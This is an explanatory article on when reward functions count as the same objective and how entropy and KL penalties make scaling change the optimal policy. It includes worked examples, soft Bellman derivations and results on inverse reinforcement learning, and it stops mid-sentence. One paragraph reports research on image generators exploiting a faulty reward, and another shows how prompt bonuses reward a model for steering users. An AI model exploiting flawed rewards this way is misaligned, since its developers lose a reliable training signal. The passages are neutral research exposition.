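# Why entropy- and KL-regularized objectives break the usual invariances of reward

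## When two reward functions count as the same objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns which actions to take from numerical rewards, which are produced by a rule called the reward function. Different reward functions can define the same task. For example, a game that pays in dollars and a copy that pays in cents have the same winning moves. Researchers call a change of reward an invariance of a result if it leaves that result unchanged.

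Many current training methods, including common ways of fine-tuning language models, do not maximize reward alone. They add a bonus for policies that spread their choices widely (an entropy bonus) or subtract a penalty for drifting from a fixed starting policy (a KL penalty). Objectives with such a term are called "regularized". Under them, switching the reward from dollars to cents changes what the agent learns, even though the two rewards count as the same objective without the extra term.

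### The vocabulary

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, a courier robot starts at a depot with a parcel and has to ride to a bridge and then to the customer's door, where the task ends. At each step it can ride on or wait. The reward is −1 for riding to the bridge, 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 for waiting.

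| Term | Meaning | In the courier task |
|---|---|---|
| State s | the situation at one step | the robot is at the depot |
| Action a | what the agent does there | ride |
| Policy π | a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | ride with probability 1 everywhere |
| Reward R(s, a, s′) | the number for one step from s to s′ by action a | −1 for the ride to the bridge |
| Discount factor γ | a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | with γ = 0.9, 10 points one step later count as 9 |
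| Return G | the discounted sum of rewards over one run | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Value V(s) | the expected return from state s under a given policy | for "always ride": 8 at the depot, 10 at the bridge |
| Q-function Q(s, a) | the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards | wait once at the depot, then always ride: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

Averaging the value over the starting states gives one number for the whole policy, its expected return J(π). In the courier task J is 8 for "always ride", 0 for a robot that never leaves the depot, and about 7.3 for one that tosses a coin at the depot before each step and always rides on from the bridge. Sorting all policies by J gives the policy ordering, and the optimal policies stand at the top of it. (Strictly, an optimal policy must also choose well in states that it never reaches.)

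### Sure outcomes and lotteries

Economists call a function that assigns a number to each outcome a utility function. If someone only has to rank outcomes that are certain, rather than policies, the numbers carry no information beyond their order, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, if outcomes A, B and C have utilities 0, 4 and 10, the square roots 0, 2 and roughly 3.2 give the same ranking.

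Taking the square root can change which option is preferred when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the choice is between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. With the original numbers, the toss is preferred because its expected utility is 5 and B's is 4. After the square root, the toss is worth about 1.6 and B is worth 2, so B is preferred.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to positive affine transformations, which multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 determines all the others. For any outcome in between, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between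 having it for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, so its utility must be p.

A whole run of the courier task is also an outcome, with its return as the utility, so the theorem applies to lotteries over runs. But a reward function assigns numbers to single steps, and the return is their discounted sum, so a transformation that preserves the ranking of runs when applied to returns may not preserve it when applied to rewards. Suppose one run has rewards of 3 and then 3, and another has 5 and then 0. At γ = 0.9, their returns are 5.7 and 5. Squaring is an increasing transformation for non-negative numbers, but squaring each reward changes the returns to 17.1 and 25, which reverses the ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, determined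 which reward transformations preserve the ranking of all possible stretches of a run. Positive scaling preserves it in every task. Other increasing transformations preserve it only in some tasks, and only if they map zero to zero.

### Three changes that keep the policy ordering

Each policy amounts to a lottery over runs, but the agent cannot choose every possible lottery because its policy does not change the environment's transition probabilities. As a result, more reward functions count as the same objective than would if the agent could choose any lottery.

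Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Double the courier's rewards to −2 and 20, and every policy's J doubles.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ of states (the potential) that is zero at terminal states, and replace R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the depot has a potential of 3, the bridge 10 and the customer's door 0. The reward for riding to the bridge becomes −1 + 9 − 3 = 5, and the reward for delivery becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Waiting now gives −0.3 at the depot and −1 at the bridge. Every policy's return from the depot falls by exactly 3, the depot's potential, even though all the positive reward now comes on the first leg. The return of "always ride" falls from 8 to 5, and the return of waiting at the depot forever falls from 0 to −0.3/(1 − 0.9) = −3. The added terms cancel because each step adds the discounted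 potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Discounting shrinks the last term to zero as the run goes on, so only −Φ of the starting state remains.

Ng, Harada and Russell studied these potentials in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) because practitioners often add extra rewards to guide a learner, and these can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a bicycle-riding agent bonuses for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting them repeatedly. Without discounting, a bonus derived from a potential avoids this problem because it sums to zero around any closed loop (Brown University course slides, 2024).

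Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, but it can change which policy is best if the constant stops when the task ends. If Φ equals c/(γ − 1) in every state, each step gains exactly c, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count constant shifts as shaping. But this potential is not zero at the end of the task. Suppose the courier receives 1 extra point per step until delivery. "Always ride" then earns 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, while waiting at the depot forever earns 10, so the best policy is to never set off. If the extra point continues after delivery, every policy gains 10 and the ordering stays the same. Skalse and colleagues exclude the harmful version by requiring in their definition that Φ be zero at terminal states.

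Successor redistribution requires an action with an uncertain result. Suppose the courier tries a shortcut that reaches the bridge with probability 0.75 and leads back to the depot with probability 0.25. One reward function gives a reward of 4 for reaching the bridge and 0 for returning to the depot. Another gives 0 for reaching the bridge and 12 for returning to the depot. The expected reward is 3 under both, and no policy can change the probabilities, so every policy has the same J under both. In general, two reward functions differ by successor redistribution if, for each state and action, they have the same expected reward over the possible next states. Rewards for impossible steps can therefore take any value. This freedom disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action.

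The two reward functions are equivalent only if the shortcut works with the given probability. If it worked half the time, their expected rewards would be 2 and 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a redistribution of reward that had no effect in the old environment can produce any expected reward in the new one.

Skalse and Abate prove that the list is complete. For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other. (They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.)

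One direction follows by arithmetic. Scaling multiplies J by a positive number, shaping subtracts the expected potential of the starting state, and redistribution does not change J. The new J is therefore the old J times a positive number, plus a constant.

The converse follows from a geometric argument. Each policy has a vector of transition frequencies, which gives the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition. J is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is linear in them. The frequency vectors of all policies form a solid region in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Two linear functions that rank all points of a solid region alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Counting dimensions then shows that shaping and redistribution account for every change of reward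 that shifts J by a constant, possibly zero. For example, with two actions and three states, none of them terminal, a reward function has 18 entries. Shaping and redistribution account for 15 dimensions, so the policy ordering depends only on the remaining 3, and only on their proportions because positive scaling preserves the ordering.

Fewer changes to a reward function preserve the objective for someone who can choose freely among lotteries over runs. Skalse and colleagues show that the only such changes are positive scaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to rewards on steps that no run can reach. Redistributing reward between reachable states no longer preserves the objective, because such a person could choose the run in which the shortcut fails.

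### Same best policy, different ordering

People often use "the same objective" in a weaker sense, to mean that the same policies are optimal. In a task with one state and three actions, suppose one reward function gives the actions 10, 8 and 0, and another gives them 10, 2 and 0. The actions have the same order under both functions, so the same policy is optimal, but the order of other policies can differ. A policy that chooses between the best and worst actions by coin toss gets an average reward of 5 per step under both functions. A policy that always takes the middle action gets 8 under the first function, which is better than the coin toss, and 2 under the second, which is worse.

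Skalse and Abate prove that in every task larger than one state and two actions, some pair of reward functions agrees on which policies are optimal but disagrees on how to order the rest. With one state and two actions, a policy is determined by the probability of the better action, and a higher probability is always better, so two reward functions with the same optimal policies also give the same ordering.

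Their condition for equal optimal policies is correspondingly loose. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when one can assign to each state s a number ψ(s) such that, for every action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here S′ is the random next state and E the expectation over it. In other words, one may choose new values for the states at will, provided that the old best actions attain them and the rest fall short. How far they fall short does not matter.

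*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also contains a converse, which states that any change other than scaling and shaping may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the task. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because they take the transition probabilities as given, whereas Ng and colleagues looked for changes that are safe without knowledge of the task's dynamics. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* adds that Porteus had described such transformations in 1975 and that the 1999 converse relies on a technical assumption about the transition dynamics.

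Which standard to use depends on how well the agent optimizes. If training reliably found an optimal policy, it would be enough for the two reward functions to agree on which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often lack this guarantee, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. That seems right for most practical training, because an agent that falls short of the optimum can learn a different policy if the ordering of suboptimal policies changes.

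### A test for sameness

Skalse and colleagues give a general definition that covers these comparisons. For any object f(R) computed from a reward function R, two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Whether two rewards are "the same objective" therefore depends on f. The rewards (10, 8, 0) and (10, 2, 0) are in the same class if f returns the set of optimal policies, but not if it returns the policy ordering. If f returns the optimal Q-function, the classes are smaller still, and rewards in the same class can differ only by successor redistribution, because shaping and scaling both change the Q-values.

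If f determines an object g, then reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For example, the policy ordering determines the optimal policies, so reward functions with the same ordering have the same optimal policies. The converse fails, since the three-action example shows that reward functions with the same optimal policies can order policies differently.

Someone inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour cannot tell which member of an equivalence class is the right one, even with unlimited data. Choosing the wrong member does no damage when the inferred reward function is used.

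For the policies that regularized objectives produce, the corresponding classes in Skalse and Abate allow shaping and redistribution but not scaling. Scaling does preserve every ranking considered so far, whether of sure outcomes, lotteries, runs or policies, because each ranking depends only on which of two numbers is larger, and multiplying both by the same positive factor doesn't change that.

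## How an entropy or KL penalty turns rewards into probabilities

In a regularized objective, reward comes in units such as dollars or cents, while entropy and KL divergence come in nats. A coefficient β, called the temperature, sets how much reward one nat is worth. The best policy under this objective is usually random, and a formula gives its probabilities in terms of the rewards.

The formula is simplest for one-step tasks, such as fine-tuning a language model on whole responses. Here the state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and the reward is a number r(x, y).

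### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads its choices:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x).

The sum runs over all responses, and the logarithm is natural. A fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33 nats, and a choice whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. With n options the maximum is log n, which only the uniform policy reaches.

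KL divergence measures how far a policy lies from a reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model answers a prompt with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. This model is the reference. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log(1/0.70) ≈ 0.36 nats from the reference, and one that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 nats. The rarer a response is under the reference, the larger the divergence of a policy that always gives it. If the reference gives a response zero probability, any policy that sometimes produces it has infinite divergence.

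For a single choice, an entropy bonus is a special case of a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals H(π) plus the expected value of log π_ref under π. If the reference is uniform over n responses, that expected value is −log n for every policy, so the penalty and the bonus differ only by a constant and give the same best policy.

### The objective and its solution

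The KL-regularized objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that π produces. Researchers use it both when the reward comes from a model of human preferences and when it comes from an automatic check of correctness, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). Many practical algorithms optimize only an approximation, so the solution below describes the target of training, which a trained model may miss.

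*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the penalty can be folded into the reward, so that each response earns r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Because this quantity depends on the policy, it is not a reward function in the sense of the previous section, and the theorems about equivalent rewards do not apply to it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy in a few steps, and credit the result to earlier work that goes back to Peters and Schaal (2007). Both terms of the objective are averages over the responses that π produces, so for one prompt it equals

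Σ π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the bracket can absorb the reward into the logarithm:

−β log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ).

The product π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) gives each response a weight. The weights do not generally sum to 1, so call their sum Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

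Each weight is then Z(x) times π*(y|x). Putting this back into the bracket and summing over responses turns the whole objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. The same argument applies to each prompt separately. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt multiplies every weight and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so π* does not change.

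The last formula also implies that any policy π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains. Maximizing the regularized objective therefore amounts to matching π*. This distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the same policy using Lagrange multipliers. At the optimum, the reward of a response minus its share of the penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref), must be the same for every response. If one response had a higher net score than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. Its penalty grows with its probability, which removes the advantage. Without the penalty, the objective is just expected reward, which is linear in the probabilities, so putting all the probability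 on one best response is always optimal. The KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum.

### A worked example

Let the rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, and let β be 1. Then A, the response the reference produces most often, has the lowest reward, and C, the rarest, has the highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Best policy | Weight with rewards doubled | Best policy with rewards doubled |
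|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 1.75 | 1 | Z = 5.28 | 1 |

With the original rewards, the worst response is the most likely one under the best policy. This policy has an expected reward of 0.81 and a divergence of 0.25 nats, so its regularized value is 0.56, or log 1.75. The untrained reference has an expected reward of 0.35 and no penalty, so its value is 0.35. A policy that always gives the best response, C, has an expected reward of 2 but a penalty of 3.00, so its value is −1.00, which is lower than the reference's.

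The net scores are also equal, as the condition requires. A is less likely than under the reference, so its share of the penalty is negative and its net score is 0 + 0.56 = 0.56. The net score is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 for B and 2 − 1.44 = 0.56 for C.

Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 while keeping β at 1 reverses the order of the probabilities, making C the most likely response and A the least likely, even though the ranking of the rewards has not changed. Halving β instead has the same effect, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β.

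The formula also depends on the order of the two policies inside the divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, the best policy is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the original rewards and β = 1, Λ is about 2.11 and the probabilities of A, B and C are roughly 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so C already comes first. This matters in practice because the paper also reports that GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, may have estimated this reversed divergence by accident. The rest of this discussion uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual choice.

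### Very high and very low temperatures

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the best policy approaches the reference. At β = 10 the probabilities in the example are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the best policy approaches the uniform policy.

As β falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. At β = 0.25, C already has a probability of 0.91. If several responses share the highest reward, they keep the proportions they had under the reference. For example, if B and C both had a reward of 1 and A had a reward of 0, the limit would give B a probability of 5/6 and C a probability of 1/6. Without any penalty, every mixture of B and C would be equally good, so the objective would not single out this one.

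If rewards are finite, π* at any positive temperature gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference, because the exponential is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to produce only a few kinds of response, but the guarantee is weak. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses with equal reference probability, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that they describe as commonly used. The better response is then e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, so in practice the worse response will never be sampled.

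Real models may also fail to reach the low-temperature limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which every answer is either valid or invalid. The ideal limit is the reference restricted to valid answers, but a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution. It can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, since it only has to make each word of that answer likely given the words before. The paper therefore predicts, qualitatively, that training at small β tends towards a policy with few distinct answers, even though the exact solution would preserve the variety of the reference.

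### When one response overtakes another

Comparing two responses is easier than computing the whole policy, because Z(x) cancels. For responses y and y′,

π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] × exp( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β ).

Response y is the likelier of the two if the right-hand side exceeds 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition

(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β > log( π_ref(y′|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

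y becomes more probable than y′ when its reward advantage over y′, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of y′'s probability to y's under the reference.

In the example, A starts out 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 times as likely as B. The logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03, slightly more than the reward gap of 1, so at β = 1 B is still slightly less likely than A. B passes A once β drops below 0.97. C passes A below 0.76 and B below 0.62. As β falls, the order from most to least likely changes from A-B-C to B-A-C, then to B-C-A and finally to C-B-A.

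GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation with two groups of good responses. The first group had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. By the rule, the policy's preference should switch between the groups at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the first group at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

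When two responses have equal rewards, the left side of the condition is zero at every temperature β, so the response that was rarer under the reference stays rarer. Equal rewards are common in mathematical training tasks, where every correct answer receives a reward of 1. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged.

*GARDO* (2025) uses the same ratio to explain how image-generating models come to exploit a faulty reward. If two images are equally likely under the reference and the reward function scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces that image more often, by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference between their rewards.

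### Tasks of several steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal Q-function assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. With an entropy bonus at each step, a smooth version of the maximum takes its place. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the resulting soft Bellman equation. In the notation used here it is

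Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ], with V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. The best policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards plus β times the expected discounted entropy of the choices from s onwards. As β goes to zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. With a KL penalty, each term of the sum gains a factor π_ref(a|s), and so does the policy. In a one-step task, V is then β log Z.

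At the bridge, the courier robot from the previous section can ride on for 10 points or wait a step. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft value of the bridge must satisfy V = log(exp(10) + exp(0.9V)). Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, repeatedly inserting the current estimate on the right converges to the solution. Starting from 0, the estimates are 10.00, 10.31 and 10.40, and they converge to about 10.43. The courier therefore rides on with probability exp(10 − 10.43) ≈ 0.65. The soft value exceeds the 10 points available because the objective also rewards varied behaviour.

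The policy from this equation is the soft-optimal policy. Researchers sometimes confuse it with the Boltzmann-rational policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function. (Skalse and colleagues define both, but write β for the inverse of the temperature.) The Boltzmann-rational courier values riding on at 10 and waiting at 9, so it rides on with probability 0.73. It samples its current action, but Q* is calculated as if it will act optimally from the next step on. In one-step tasks there is no later behaviour to value, so the two policies are the same.

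In longer tasks, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies can disagree about which action is more likely. Suppose a courier reaches a fork. The left road leads to one door, where a delivery earns a reward of 2. The right road leads to a yard with four doors, where a delivery to any one of them earns 1. There is no discounting, and β is 1. The ordinary optimal values are 2 for left and 1 for right, so a Boltzmann-rational courier turns left with probability 0.73. For a soft-optimal courier, the choice among four doors adds log 4 to the value of the right road, raising it to 2.39, so this courier turns left with probability 0.40.

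If all five doors give the same reward, a Boltzmann-rational courier turns left half the time and a soft-optimal one a fifth of the time, whatever the temperature. In a task without chance or discounting, the soft-optimal policy gives each complete run a probability proportional to exp(return/β), so five equally good runs get a fifth each. A KL penalty multiplies this weight by the run's probability under the reference policy. A soft-optimal language model therefore gives a response the same probability whether the response is treated as a single action or as a series of words. A Boltzmann-rational choice of each word would generally give different probabilities for whole responses.

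Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the soft-optimal policy is also unique in multi-step tasks with a KL penalty. They also show that in finite tasks, as the temperature approaches zero, this policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy with the smallest total penalty, provided that some optimal policy has a finite penalty. If the reference policy excludes every optimal action, lowering the temperature does not bring those actions back. They also propose a method that computes soft Q-values at one temperature and picks actions at a higher one. As both temperatures fall, the ratio of the lower to the higher shrinks to zero, and the resulting policy approaches the reference restricted to the optimal actions in each state. This limit keeps more variety within states than the limit of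 the soft-optimal policy.

### Why researchers use these models

Both policies serve as models of noisy human choice. A program that infers a person's goals from their behaviour has to allow for mistakes, and people plausibly make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used the Boltzmann-rational policy, while Ziebart (2010) developed the soft-optimal one under the name of maximum causal entropy. The choice between them affects the conclusions. If an observer sees the courier turn left 40% of the time and knows that β is 1, the soft-optimal model implies that the left door gives 1 point more than the others, while the Boltzmann-rational model implies that it gives about 0.4 points less.

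Exploration is a second reason to add an entropy bonus. An agent that settles early on one way of doing a task may never discover a better one. The bonus rewards it for continuing to use several good ways, and for reaching states from which many remain open. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that random choice based on ordinary values does not reward reaching such states. In simulations with swimming and walking robots, they found that their method explored better than the conventional alternatives and that its policies were a better starting point for learning new skills.

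In fine-tuning, the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Jaques and colleagues called an early version "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017. A reward model learns from human judgements of a limited range of responses, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term, which are to keep the model where those scores are reliable and to preserve varied responses. The penalty almost always reduces the reward the model achieves, and β sets how much extra reward a response needs to justify a given departure from the original model.

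## Which changes of reward leave the regularized policy unchanged

With an entropy bonus or KL penalty at a fixed temperature, potential shaping and successor redistribution still leave the optimal policy unchanged, but positive scaling does not. No other change to the reward preserves the optimal policy in every state. The proof is short because the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward.

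### One response per prompt

When the model gives a single response to each prompt, the best policy is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same best policy, with the same β and the same reference. The first term on the right is then the same for both, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

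r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = β log Z₁(x) − β log Z₂(x).

The right-hand side does not mention the response. Conversely, as shown earlier, adding a constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt does not change the policy. So two rewards give the same policy exactly when their difference depends on the prompt alone. (Responses that the reference never produces are an exception, since their rewards have no effect.)

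In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 give the same policy, but 0, 1 and 2.1 do not. Someone who knows the reference, the policy and β can recover the differences between the rewards. C is about 4.22 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and B is about 1.55 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios, 1.44 and 0.44, differ by 1, so with β = 1 the reward of C must exceed that of B by 1. Without the penalty, someone who knew the best policy could tell only that C has the highest reward.

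### Tasks of several steps

Let Q and V be the soft values under a reward R, and shape R with a potential Φ. The new soft values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s). To check this, put them into the soft Bellman equation with the shaped reward:

E[ R(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(S′) − Φ(S′)) ] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The two terms with γΦ(S′) cancel. The other half of the equation also holds, because exp(−Φ(s)/β) is a common factor of every term in the sum:

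β log Σ exp( (Q(s, a) − Φ(s))/β ) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s) are the soft values of the shaped reward. The optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/β), and Φ(s) cancels in Q − V, so the policy stays the same. With a KL penalty, each term of the sum that defines V also has a factor π_ref(a|s), which shaping does not change, so the policy is again unchanged.

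In the courier task with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft value of the bridge is 10.43, and the courier rides on with probability exp(10 − 10.43) ≈ 0.65. Giving the bridge a potential of 10 changes the reward for delivery to 0 and the reward for waiting to −1. The soft value of the bridge drops to 0.43, and the courier still rides on with probability exp(0 − 0.43) ≈ 0.65.

Successor redistribution is even simpler. The reward enters the soft Q-function only through its average over next states, and redistribution preserves that average.

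For the converse, suppose that R₁ and R₂ have the same soft-optimal policy π. Since β log π(a|s) equals Q − V under both rewards,

Q₁(s, a) − V₁(s) = Q₂(s, a) − V₂(s).

Writing each Q-value as expected reward plus γ times the expected next value, and setting Φ = V₁ − V₂, turns this into

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[ R₁(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) ].

So shaping R₁ with Φ gives a reward with the same expectation as R₂ for every state and action. Any remaining difference is successor redistribution. Both values are zero at terminal states, so Φ is zero there too, as the definition of shaping requires.

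Skalse and colleagues prove this for soft-optimal policies. They prove the same result for Boltzmann-rational policies, which use the ordinary optimal values instead of the soft ones. The two models therefore have the same equivalence classes of rewards, although a given class generally yields a different policy under each model.

Neither β nor π_ref appears in the description of the classes. Two rewards that give the same policy as each other at β = 1 therefore also do so at β = 0.01, or with another reference that allows the same actions, although the policy they share at β = 1 differs from the one they share at β = 0.01.

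If an observer sees only runs of the task and not the policy, the classes of equivalent rewards are slightly larger. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards on steps that no run can reach can then also take any value. Soft-optimal policies with an entropy bonus take every action with positive probability, so enough runs let an observer infer the policy in every reachable state.

### All rewards behind one policy

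Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same ambiguity from the side of the policy. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward on states and actions then has this policy as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

f(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

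The policy does not restrict the state values v(s). A reward on states and actions has |S||A| entries, but the policy fixes only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves one free number per state, v(s).

Setting v to zero everywhere gives f = β log π, so every such policy is soft-optimal for a reward made of its own log probabilities. At the bridge, this reward is log 0.65 ≈ −0.43 for riding on and log 0.35 ≈ −1.05 for waiting. A courier with this reward behaves exactly like the original but has no reason to plan, because every state has a soft value of zero. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a demonstrator of this kind, who ignores the future. This assumption does not harm imitation in the original environment, where the inferred reward reproduces the policy.

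Economists had met the problem earlier in models of repeated choice, where a person picks the action with the highest sum of value and a random shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same form as the soft-optimal policy. Magnac and Thesmar, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), showed that choices alone do not determine the utilities in such models, but that they do once the researcher fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the utility of one reference action.

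The formula above shows why one reference action is enough. Suppose an observer of the courier knows that waiting earns 0. At the bridge, waiting leads back to the bridge, so the formula becomes

0 = log 0.352 + v − 0.9v.

This gives v ≈ 10.4. Riding on leads to a terminal state of value 0, so its reward is log 0.648 + 10.4 ≈ 10, which is correct. In a larger task, the known rewards of the reference action give one equation per state, which is enough to find all the values when γ is below 1. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed reward of the reference action. If waiting actually had a reward of −1 per step, the true value of the bridge would be lower, and the observer would infer too high a reward for delivery.

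*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the position and steering angle of a vehicle. The result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards on states and actions. Two rewards then have the same soft-optimal policy in every state exactly when they differ by shaping, with a potential that may change from step to step. The proof again uses the difference between the two value functions as the potential. If only the distribution of runs has to match, the reward can also change on any set of states and actions that runs enter with probability zero. In a continuous space such a set can be large, for example a line in a plane.

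### Prompts that depend on earlier responses

In the one-step case, adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the regularized policy unchanged, because the model cannot choose its prompts. In a dialogue, a response influences what the user writes next, so a bonus on some prompts rewards the model for eliciting them.

Suppose a model can answer a first question briefly or in full, and the reference policy does each half the time. After a brief answer the user asks a follow-up question, and after a full answer the user says thanks. The model then responds once more and the conversation ends. All rewards are 0, β is 1 and there is no discounting, so the reference policy is optimal. If we add 2 to the reward of every possible response to the follow-up, the probabilities of those responses stay the same because their rewards all rise equally. But the soft value of reaching the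 follow-up rises from 0 to 2, so a brief first answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a full one, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

Subtracting 2 from the reward for the brief answer undoes the change. The two adjustments together are potential shaping, with a potential of −2 at the follow-up question and 0 elsewhere. Shaping allows a bonus on a prompt only if an offsetting amount is subtracted from the reward for the responses that lead there.

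A bonus c(s) that depends only on the current state is harmless exactly when some potential satisfies

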